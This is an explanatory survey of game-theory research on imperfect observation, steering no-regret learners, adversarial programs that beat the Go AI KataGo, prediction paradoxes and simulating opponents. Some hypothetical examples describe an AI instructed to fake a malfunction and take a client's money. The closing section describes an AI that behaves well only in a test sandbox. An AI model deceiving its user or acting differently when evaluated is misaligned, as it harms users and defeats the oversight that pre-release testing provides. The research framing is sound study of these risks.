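More watching solves this problem, but only if the owner sticks to fixed odds. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studied a leader who simply acts first and a follower who sees her action once, imperfectly. It found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

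Suppose the owner in the warehouse game decides whether to hire a guard, and the burglar then looks over the fence, but what he sees is wrong 1% of the time. She cannot be certain to hire a guard in equilibrium. If he were sure that she would, he would stay away even when he saw no guard, because he would assume that he had missed him. She could then save the cost of the guard and get 4. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one from the simultaneous game. She hires no guard, he breaks in whatever he sees, and she gets 2, even though he sees correctly 99% of the time.

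van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the original Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

In the warehouse game, the owner hires a guard with probability 0.99. If the burglar sees a guard, he stays away. If he sees none, either he has missed a guard (0.99 × 0.01) or there is none (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so he is indifferent, and he stays away 49% of the time. Hiring a guard then raises the chance that he stays away by 0.98 × 0.51, or one half. That increase is worth 1 to the owner, exactly what the guard costs, so she is indifferent too. She gets 2.99, almost the 3 she would get if he saw perfectly. She can't get near 3.5, because he is looking at tonight's decision and not at a commitment to hire with a given probability.

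If the burglar's observation is wrong with probability e, the defender loses e/(1 − 2e) compared with perfect observation. At e = 0.1, this loss is 0.125. Once e exceeds 1/4, a guard no longer changes the burglar's behaviour enough to be worth hiring, and the defender's payoff returns to 2.

In a third equilibrium, she hires a guard only 1% of the time and gets 2.01, so she cannot tell from the mathematics alone what to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens found that a theory for choosing between equilibria selects the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. People seem to favour that outcome too. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test of four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, in which the behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger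 and Ritzberger (1996) extended the more hopeful result to games with more players. They showed that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise approximately survives when the noise is small.

### When looking has a price

The follower may be able to observe the leader accurately, but only at a cost. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including competition between firms over quantities or prices, even a small observation cost removes the value of commitment. The follower will not pay to see what he already expects, and if he isn't watching, the leader has no reason to keep to her commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational.

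The warehouse game has an equilibrium to which this result does not apply. Suppose looking costs the burglar 0.05. The owner hires a guard on 95% of nights, and the burglar looks on half the nights and otherwise stays away without looking. Looking guarantees him the right choice and earns him 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, the same as staying away without looking. The owner gets 3 with a guard. Without one, she gets 2 if he looks and 4 if he does not, which also averages 3. She therefore keeps the full value of committing to a guard every night, although the game also has equilibria in which she gets only 2. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that a mixed equilibrium also preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the second player pays for a more precise view of the first.

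When the players' interests are completely opposed, the watched player would rather make the other's observations less reliable. Kuhle adds decoys, such as inflatable tanks, to his scouting game. Suppose a scout reads the enemy's preparations correctly three quarters of the time. If a decoy replaces his observation in a third of cases, and always points to the wrong move, his accuracy falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, no better than guessing. A decoy that replaces his observation more often than this has to point to the right move some of the time, or the scout could gain by believing the opposite of what he sees.

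### Looking that exposes the one who looks

A scout also risks being noticed. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues, 2026) studies a chase in which a pursuer can ask for the evader's position at any time, but each request reveals the pursuer's own position to the evader, who then shoots. The chance of a hit is 50% at a certain distance, 25% at twice that distance, and so on. The pursuer wins by getting close enough to the evader before time runs out.

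The researchers trained both sides by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Their pursuer, SHADOW, has one part that steers, one that decides when to look, and one that predicts where the evader has gone since the last look. They tested SHADOW and several other pursuers in 500 chases each against a trained evader.

| Pursuer | Wins | Gets shot | Runs out of time |
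|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| Looks at random, about every second step | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
| Looks every 10 steps | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Looks every 40 steps | 57.6% | 41.6% | 1.0% |
| Looks every 50 steps | 27.6% | 27.4% | 45.0% |
| SHADOW | 62.0% | 35.0% | 3.0% |

Looking too often was worse than never looking. In an earlier model by Yunhan Huang and Quanyan Zhu, where the evader could not shoot, looking at regular intervals was optimal. Here a regular schedule did nearly as well as SHADOW, but only with the right interval. Adding ten steps to that interval cut the win rate by more than half because the evader had time to get away. SHADOW does not need a fixed interval because it tends to look when its prediction has become uncertain.

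Prediction partly replaces looking. Against an evader that could not predict the pursuer's position, adding the prediction part raised SHADOW's win rate from 47% to 62%, even though it looked on only 15% of steps instead of 24%. Each look also became more valuable. To measure this, La Gatta and colleagues divide the pursuer's average payoff when looking carries no extra fee by the number of times it looks. The result is the highest fee per look at which the pursuer would still break even. This break-even fee was 31.5 when neither side could predict the other, 52.1 when only the pursuer could, and 13.1 when only the evader could.

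SHADOW is not the best pursuer against every opponent. Against an evader trained by a different method, it won 29% of chases, while a pursuer that looked at regular intervals won 32%. The researchers also did not show that the trained strategies form an equilibrium. How much risk a pursuer should take depends on its payoffs. Another trained pursuer won 40% of chases and was shot in only 4%, which might be the better record if drones are expensive to replace.

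## The player whose rule is known: learning algorithms, shallow search and Go programs

By watching the warehouse owner, the burglar learned how often she hired a guard. If she knows how he decides based on what he sees, she can choose her moves accordingly. Knowing how an opponent decides also helps against a player who looks only a few moves ahead, and against a strong program that never changes how it plays.

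### Learning without regret

A simple way to play a repeated game is to favour the actions that would have earned the most so far. A learner's regret is what it could have earned by playing the best single action in every round, minus what it did earn. If a learner earned 40 over 100 rounds, and the best single action would have earned 55, its regret is 15. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

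Fictitious play always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. In matching pennies, an opponent who knows this rule can predict every choice and win every round. The learner then loses 1 per round, while the better of always heads and always tails would have at least broken even. No-regret algorithms avoid this by randomising. A popular one, multiplicative weights, plays each action with a probability proportional to e^(η × total), where the total is what the action would have earned so far. A higher learning rate η favours the leading action more strongly.

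Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask how a planner should play against a no-regret algorithm when she knows its payoffs. They prove that she can always get very close to her Stackelberg value, the most she could earn by openly committing to a strategy, as long as the learner has no action it could give up without ever earning less.

The warehouse owner does not have to announce her schedule or convince the burglar that she will keep to it. If she hires a guard on a random 51% of nights, the burglar earns slightly less on average by breaking in than by staying away, so a burglar who uses a no-regret learning algorithm can break in on only a shrinking share of nights. Her average payoff approaches the 3.49 she would get by committing to this schedule.

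### Leading a learner astray

The planner can get much more than her Stackelberg value against some no-regret learners. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game like the one below, where the planner chooses the row and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner gets 2 only if she plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. If she commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and she loses 2. If she commits to Bottom half the time or less, she averages at most 0 whatever the learner does. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

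Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner nearly always picks the action with the highest total so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The next table shows the total each action would have earned the learner at three stages of the game.

| | After round 500 | After round 550 | After round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 0 | −450 |
| Middle | −500 | −450 | 0 |
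| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half, the learner plays Left and the planner gets 0. Left stays ahead for another 50 rounds after the planner switches to Bottom. Right then leads until the end, because Middle is so far behind that it catches up only in the last round. The learner therefore plays Right against Bottom for about 450 rounds, and the planner gets about 900, or 0.9 per round. The original game uses a smaller number in place of the learner's payoff of 0.1, and that number shrinks as the game gets longer, so the planner's average approaches 1.

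The learner earns 50 in the first half, loses 50 just after the switch and gets 0 from then on. Its total is 0, and no single action played in every round would have earned more, so it has no regret. But Middle would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it played Right.

Deng and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best-performing action. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based, and the same plan works against all of them.

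### Learners that resist

A learner can protect itself by keeping a stricter measure, swap regret, low. This measure groups the rounds by the action the learner played and adds up how much it could have gained by switching to the best single alternative in each group. In the example, the rounds in which the learner played Right give it a swap regret of 450. A learner with low swap regret would have moved to Middle soon after the switch, and the planner would have lost 2 per round from then on.

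Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a planner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with low swap regret. Across the rounds in which such a learner plays a given action, that action is close to a best response to the planner's average behaviour in those rounds. The planner therefore earns no more in those rounds than she could have by committing to that average behaviour. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour have shown how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, so such learners are not hard to build.

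Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that low swap regret is also necessary to keep a planner close to her Stackelberg value in every game. If an algorithm can have a swap regret of R, there is a game in which the planner can earn a total of R/2 more than that value would give her. The proof builds this game around the algorithm's weakness, so the algorithm may still be safe in many other games.

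Ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two kinds of game. One is any game where the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret. The burglar can only break in or stay away, so if he uses a no-regret algorithm, the owner cannot earn more than 3.5 per night in the long run with any schedule of guards.

The other is a zero-sum game, although a planner can still gain a little there. Suppose a planner wins at matching pennies when the coins differ, and the learner uses multiplicative weights. The planner alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. Whenever she plays heads, the learner's totals for the two sides are equal, so it chooses each side half the time. That round raises its total for heads, so it slightly favours heads just as she switches to tails. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*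 (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that gains of this size, about half the learning rate per round, are possible in some zero-sum games. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gain is about 0.005 per round.

In other games, a planner who can predict the learner perfectly may still be unable to work out her best plan. Assos and colleagues prove that for some games against fictitious play, no algorithm can quickly find plans arbitrarily close to the best one, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Their proof uses games with few rounds relative to the number of actions the planner has, so in a long game, a plan that loses only a little per round might still be easy to find.

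A learner with private information, such as a buyer who knows what an item is worth to him when the seller does not, needs more protection. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type of buyer may not be enough. They define a stricter condition that is enough, but their method for meeting it has to consider every way of assigning actions to types. With four actions and ten types, there are 4^10 assignments, or more than a million.

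### When the planner does not know the payoffs

So far the planner has known the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, describe two games that differ only in those payoffs. If the planner does not know which game she is playing, then whatever method she uses, some no-regret learner keeps her below her Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two. She cannot reliably infer the learner's payoffs from its play, because a no-regret learner can make some poor choices, and these can mislead her.

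The planner can do better if she knows more about how the learner adjusts. Zhang and colleagues show that, for one family of algorithms, knowing the size of the learner's steps is enough. The planner spends a small share of the rounds estimating the learner's payoffs from how its choices shift. She then commits to a strategy that leaves a margin for error, as the warehouse owner did by hiring a guard more often than necessary.

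In *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024), Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues let both players choose their algorithms strategically. A game is drawn at random, and the players play it repeatedly. One player knows which game it is, and the other gets a hint that may be wrong. There is always an equilibrium in which the fully informed player gets her Stackelberg value. In that equilibrium, she plays her best commitment in every round, and the other player uses an algorithm with low swap regret.

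The less informed player has no such guarantee. In one example with two equally likely games, her best commitment leads to a different outcome in each game. The informed player prefers the first game's outcome in both, so he would do better to act as if they were always playing the first game. No equilibrium gives the less informed player her average Stackelberg value, however long they play. A similar example exists for any hint that is less than perfectly accurate.

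In some games the uninformed player finds out which game they are playing but still cannot profit from it. If her algorithm made full use of what the informed player's moves revealed, he would have chosen moves that revealed less. She could reach her Stackelberg value if she learned from an outside source which game it was.

If neither player is fully informed, the one who starts with the worse hint can come out ahead. This can happen when her payoffs reveal the game after one round and the other player's reveal nothing.

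A learner's success can also depend on whether others see the data it learns from. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, models a firm that uses a learning algorithm to deal with its customers. The algorithm estimates the profit from each action, usually takes the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally experiments. In one example, a customer with a faulty product can ask the retailer for a repair or return the product, and she wants a repair only if the service is good. In one state of the economy, good service earns the retailer 2 if she asks for a repair and 0 if she returns the product, while poor service earns it 3 if she asks for a repair and 1 if she returns the product.

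If customers can see the algorithm's past results and can tell that it currently favours poor service, they return their products. When the algorithm tries good service, they see only an imperfect sign of it and may not believe it, as in Bagwell's model of a follower who already knows what to expect. The experiment then earns 0, so the algorithm can stay stuck with poor service and a profit of 1.

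Customers who cannot see the algorithm's history have to rely more on signs of the service itself, so the experiments show what good service is worth. Waizmann proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm whose data customers cannot see learns the best policy and earns at least as much as a firm that plans strategically. The customer in this example also gains, because she gets 3 from a repair with good service and only 1 from returning the product when service is poor.

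### Looking only a few moves ahead

Some players are predictable because they cannot think far ahead. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) models a player who looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores each position there, and picks the move with the best expected score. The opponent can reason through the whole game and knows how the limited player scores positions. She commits to a strategy, and the limited player responds as well as its lookahead allows.

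If the limited player looks one move ahead and always knows the exact position, its choices depend only on its own scores. The full reasoner can work out those choices in advance and quickly find the best strategy to commit to, unless the limited player breaks ties in her favour. If the limited player looks two moves ahead, or is unsure of the position, its choices also depend on what it expects her to do. A change in her strategy can then change its moves, and finding the best strategy becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game. Hidden information can therefore make a shallow player harder to exploit, because its opponent has a harder calculation to do.

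Kroer and Sandholm tested this in two small poker games. The simpler one, Kuhn poker, has three cards, and each player gets one. The limited player scored each position by its average result in an equilibrium. These scores are accurate only if the opponent keeps playing that equilibrium, and she may not. When the limited player looked one move ahead, it did worse than in equilibrium, even with exact scores. Looking two moves ahead was enough to avoid this.

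Adding random errors to the scores made the limited player easier to exploit. In the other game, which uses two kings and two jacks, looking two moves ahead was clearly better than looking one move ahead when the scores were accurate. When the errors were large and affected even the scores of finished hands, the extra move made little difference.

These games have only 55 and 199 positions, and the method failed to solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours. The full reasoner also has to know how the limited player scores positions. If she is wrong, trying to exploit that player may make her exploitable herself.

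### Weak programs that beat a superhuman one

Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate the best way to exploit a strong program, but another program can learn to exploit one through practice. Go has no hidden information. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they remove any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. KataGo, a free program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player.

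Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. While choosing a move, it could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internals.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead before each move. After the researchers patched KataGo to stop it from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

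The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured all of it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

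The adversary is a weak Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, they then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. They even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

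### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The new version learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and it won 47% of games with a variation on the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether the old type caused the weakness. The table shows how often ring attacks beat each defender.

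| Defender | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 steps, but worked less well against deeper search.

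In the nine-round defence, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist those attacks once they were known. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe. Their results cover KataGo only up to May 2024, so they do not show whether later versions are still vulnerable.

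### Skill and access

The adversary's advantage came from being able to play unlimited games against KataGo, whose way of playing never changed. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had not trained against. Even those rates are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs, and they suggest that programs trained in similar ways share some weaknesses.

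The Go expert had much less access to the bot but already knew what weakness to look for, so access seems to matter more for finding a weakness than for using it. By the same reasoning, if a program trained against a frozen copy of the Stratego program Ataraxos failed to exploit it, that would be stronger evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit than its twenty games against Pim Niemeijer.

A program that kept learning would be harder to exploit than a fixed one. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner cannot keep losing heavily to the same trick, because its regret would keep growing. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence in which the program updates itself while the attacker is still looking for a weakness. But multiplicative weights chooses among a fixed list of actions, and a Go program would have to learn to handle positions it has never seen. Go programs' repeated failures against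 new versions of the ring attack suggest that this is the difficult part.

### People against learning algorithms

People playing against a learning algorithm usually have neither a frozen copy to practise on nor a description of its rule. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi studied how well people do in a repeated game that has two roles with two actions each. In equilibrium, both roles earn the same on average. The favoured player should usually choose the action with the highest possible payoff, while the other player should choose their own highest-payoff action only a third of the time and so has to resist a tempting choice.

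When 64 people played the game against each other, those in the harder role chose the tempting action 48% of the time in the first block of 100 rounds and 45% in the second. Only 15% of them earned more than their opponents. Those who appeared to think more about their opponent's behaviour lost by smaller margins, but they did not earn significantly more points. Similarly, when the same learning algorithm played both roles in simulations, it earned more in the favoured role.

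In another experiment, people played against two algorithms. The simpler one used fictitious play, so it responded to how often the person had chosen each action. The more sophisticated one also accounted for how its own past choices affected the person's behaviour.

People in the favoured role earned more against the simpler algorithm than against the sophisticated one. For people in the harder role, the algorithm made no detectable difference to earnings. Griessinger and colleagues attribute this difference between the roles to the structure of the game, since people in both showed similar levels of strategic learning.

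## Simulating the opponent: one player can run a copy of the other

The program that learned to beat KataGo practised against a frozen copy of it. Some players can also run a copy of their opponent to see what it will do in the actual game. Game theorists call such a player a simulator. A simulator knows everything an ordinary player knows and more, but in some games it does worse because its opponent knows about the copy and plans around it.

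### The paradox of omniscience

In *Superior Beings* (2007, first published in 1983), the political scientist Steven Brams uses game theory to ask how people would fare against an opponent with divine powers such as omniscience. He stresses that the book is not science, since nobody can test its claims about God. But one of its results applies to any player who can predict an opponent, if the opponent knows it.

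In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, rank the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Suppose one driver can predict what the other, an ordinary driver, will do. The ordinary driver's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
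|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Ordinary driver drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the ordinary driver swerves, the predictor will foresee it and drive straight, which leaves her with 2. If she drives straight, he will foresee that and swerve, because 2 is better for him than 1, and she will get 4. So she drives straight, and the predictor gets 2.

Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. The predictor's ability to predict makes the ordinary driver a leader, because he responds to her choice as if she had made it first and shown it to him. He would gain from this ability if she did not know about it. If the ranks are treated as payoffs and she swerves half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, an ordinary opponent would average 2.5 against her. A secret predictor would average 3, getting 4 when she swerves and 2 when she does not.

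There are 78 basically different games in which two players have two actions each and rank all four outcomes without ties. Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of the same book, finds the paradox in six of them. He proposes to resolve it by letting the players move again after their first choices and think ahead to where the moves and countermoves will end. This certainly changes a game like Chicken, in which a driver cannot otherwise take back a swerve. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, argues that the paradox cannot be resolved in "normal games".

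The predictor does not have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour study a predictor who is right with probability p and always acts on his prediction. In Chicken, the ordinary driver then gets an average of 4p + (1 − p) from driving straight and 2p + 3(1 − p) from swerving, so driving straight is better for her whenever p is above one half. If a crash were worth −10 to each driver instead of 1, driving straight would be better only when p is above 13/15, or about 87%. She would then swerve against a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and he would average 3.8. Against one who is right 95% of the time, she would drive straight and he would average only 1.4, so the less accurate predictor does better.

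The predicted player can take even more when there is more to divide. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a game in which a person and an AI each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player earns the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither earns anything. A person who knows that the AI can predict her writes 9, and the AI's best response is to write 1.

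In these games, the predicted player profits by choosing something she would stick to, but may lose from being predictable if she cannot stick to a choice. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that trades stocks and a researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly. He builds a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He is cautious and will release the virus only if he predicts that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an AI that decides at that point will pay. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, which he would not have done if he had foreseen a refusal.

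### When prediction helps both players

Brams and Kilgour also find eight games in which a good enough predictor leads both players to an outcome they would not reach in ordinary equilibrium play. One of these games describes a seller who can keep or break a promise and a buyer who can trust her or refuse to deal. The seller's payoff is listed first.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
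| Seller keeps the promise | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Seller breaks the promise | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Without prediction, the seller does better by breaking the promise whatever the buyer does, so the buyer refuses. The seller gets 2 and the buyer gets 3. If the buyer can predict the seller's choice with accuracy p, the seller earns 3p + (1 − p) on average by keeping the promise and 2p + 4(1 − p) by breaking it, so she keeps it if p is above 3/4. With perfect prediction, the seller gets 3 and the buyer gets 4.

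This works because the buyer wants to trust a seller who keeps promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, a predictor wants to defect whatever he foresees, so his ability to predict doesn't by itself give the other player a reason to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers do whatever they predict the AI will do, cooperating earns the AI 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting earns it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But programmers who only wanted the highest payoff would defect in both cases, so the AI needs a reason to believe that they will cooperate if they predict that it will.

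Brams and Kilgour apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, with the United States as the predictor. The Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba or keep them there, and the United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites. Brams and Kilgour argue that the Americans preferred bombing the missiles to leaving them in place. With this ranking, the Soviet Union does best to withdraw if it thinks American predictions are right more than half the time. Many analysts have instead described the crisis as a game of Chicken. In that game, a Soviet Union that expected correct predictions would have kept the missiles, because the Americans would have settled for a blockade. The Soviet Union did withdraw, but this is weak evidence for the model, since Brams and Kilgour chose the rankings knowing how the crisis had ended.

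### Paying to simulate

Brams's predictor has to predict, whereas *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a player who can choose whether to simulate the opponent, with an amount deducted from their payoff if they do.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble lets Alice see some of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. The AI cannot tell whether it is in the sandbox, or at least cannot react to being there. The table gives payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

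| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The last row follows from the other two. If the simulation shows that the AI will cooperate, Alice trusts it and gets 25 − 7 = 18. If it shows a betrayal, she walks out and loses only the 7.

Without the last row, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If she trusted Bobble even occasionally, Bobble would always betray her, since Bobble gets 150 from betraying her and only 25 from cooperating. In these equilibria, Bobble plans to betray her with a probability of at least 1/5, which is enough to keep her from trusting Bobble.

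Simulation adds an equilibrium in which Alice and Bobble usually cooperate. Alice sometimes simulates Bobble and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble sometimes betrays her. Both randomise, so Alice must be indifferent between simulating and trusting, and Bobble between cooperating and betraying.

Bobble gets 25 if it cooperates, whether or not Alice simulates. If it betrays her, it gets 150 when she trusts it blindly and 0 when she simulates. The two options have the same expected payoff when 150 × (chance of blind trust) = 25. So Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150 = 1/6 and simulates with probability 5/6.

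Simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 7 but avoids a loss of 100 if Bobble is about to betray her. She is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly when 100 × (chance of betrayal) = 7, so Bobble betrays her with probability 0.07. If she trusts blindly, she gets 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25. If she simulates, she gets 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25. Bobble gets 25.

Both do better than the 0 they get when Alice walks out, and Bobble robs her in only about 1.2% of cases (0.07 × 1/6). Together they get 41.25 of the 50 they could have shared. Of the missing 8.75, about 5.8 is spent on simulations and 2.9 is profit lost when a simulation exposes a betrayal. Alice bears all of this loss.

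The option to simulate does not guarantee cooperation. If Alice expects Bobble to betray her with a probability of at least 0.72, a simulation is not worth 7 to her, because she would probably just walk out after seeing the result. So in some equilibria she still walks out without simulating.

### Why cheaper simulation is not used more

One might expect Alice to simulate more often as the price falls. In the cooperative equilibrium, she does not.

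| Price of simulating | Alice simulates | Bobble betrays | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 of the time | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 5/6 of the time | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 5/6 of the time | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |

Alice's probability of simulating Bobble, 5/6, depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so the price of a simulation doesn't affect it. Bobble would always betray her if she simulated less often, and never if she simulated more often, in which case she would be wasting her money. When the price falls, Bobble has to betray her less often, or she would strictly prefer to simulate every time.

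Alice would simulate less often only if Bobble had less to gain from betrayal. If betrayal brought Bobble 50 instead of 150, Alice would simulate half the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds generally. Except at a limited number of prices, where the equilibrium can jump, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the price changes, while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly. In the trust game, one such jump occurs at a price of 20, above which Alice never simulates.

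Bobble therefore has a strong reason to get the price below 20. Lowering it further gains Bobble nothing in the cooperative equilibrium, but it does give some protection against distrust. At a price of 1, Alice would walk out without looking only if she thought betrayal was at least 96% likely.

If simulating is free, Bobble always cooperates in the cooperative equilibrium. If someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does, which puts Bobble in the position of a leader who commits to a single action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if such a commitment would make both players better off than in any equilibrium of the original game, a low enough price for simulation creates an equilibrium that both prefer to all the original ones, as long as the simulator always has a clear best response.

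### When simulation hurts

In a zero-sum game, simulation can only help the simulator, as it helped the spy in matching pennies. In other games, it can leave the simulator worse off. The game below is an example, with the simulator's payoff listed first.

| | Simulated player: Left | Simulated player: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator: Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the simulated player prefers Left whatever the simulator does. She responds with Down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If he knows that she will simulate him, Left will lead her to play Down, which gives him 1, and Right will lead her to play Up, which gives him 2. He chooses Right, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1. If simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria. If someone pays her to simulate, only the outcome that is worse for her remains an equilibrium. Access to free simulation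 can therefore leave her worse off, even though using it is optional.

The loss of payoff from simulating matters in Chicken too. A player who always simulates the other driver ends up swerving. But if she can choose whether to simulate, and doing so lowers her payoff even slightly, there is also an equilibrium in which she drives straight without simulating and the other driver swerves. Any equilibrium without randomising survives when a player gains the option to simulate at a loss, because she has no reason to accept the loss to learn what she already expects. Brams's paradox is therefore most serious for a player who has to simulate.

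Simulation can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on privacy. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them puts his share in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to steal it, but there are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so she does not try. If she can cheaply simulate him choosing the password, she will learn it and take the money, which leaves her with 200 and him with −10. He expects this and refuses to start the business, so both get 0. She would be better off if she could prove that she could not simulate him.

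In some games, both players do best when the price of simulation is neither zero nor too high. If simulation is free, the simulator takes too much and the other player opts out, while if it is too expensive, the simulator has reason to opt out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a widely held assumption in computer science, no fast method can tell for every game whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the original ones. But a program can quickly find every equilibrium in games with typical payoffs where simulating the opponent lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly.

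### Testing an AI before release

A company also simulates an AI when it tests copies on sample tasks before release to find out how other copies will behave with real users. The trust game suggests that such testing can make trust possible, but this depends on the copy Alice runs being the same as the AI she ends up with, and on the AI being unable to act differently in the sandbox. Otherwise Bobble could give her the wrong code, or an AI that behaves well only in the sandbox, and her $7,000 would buy no information.

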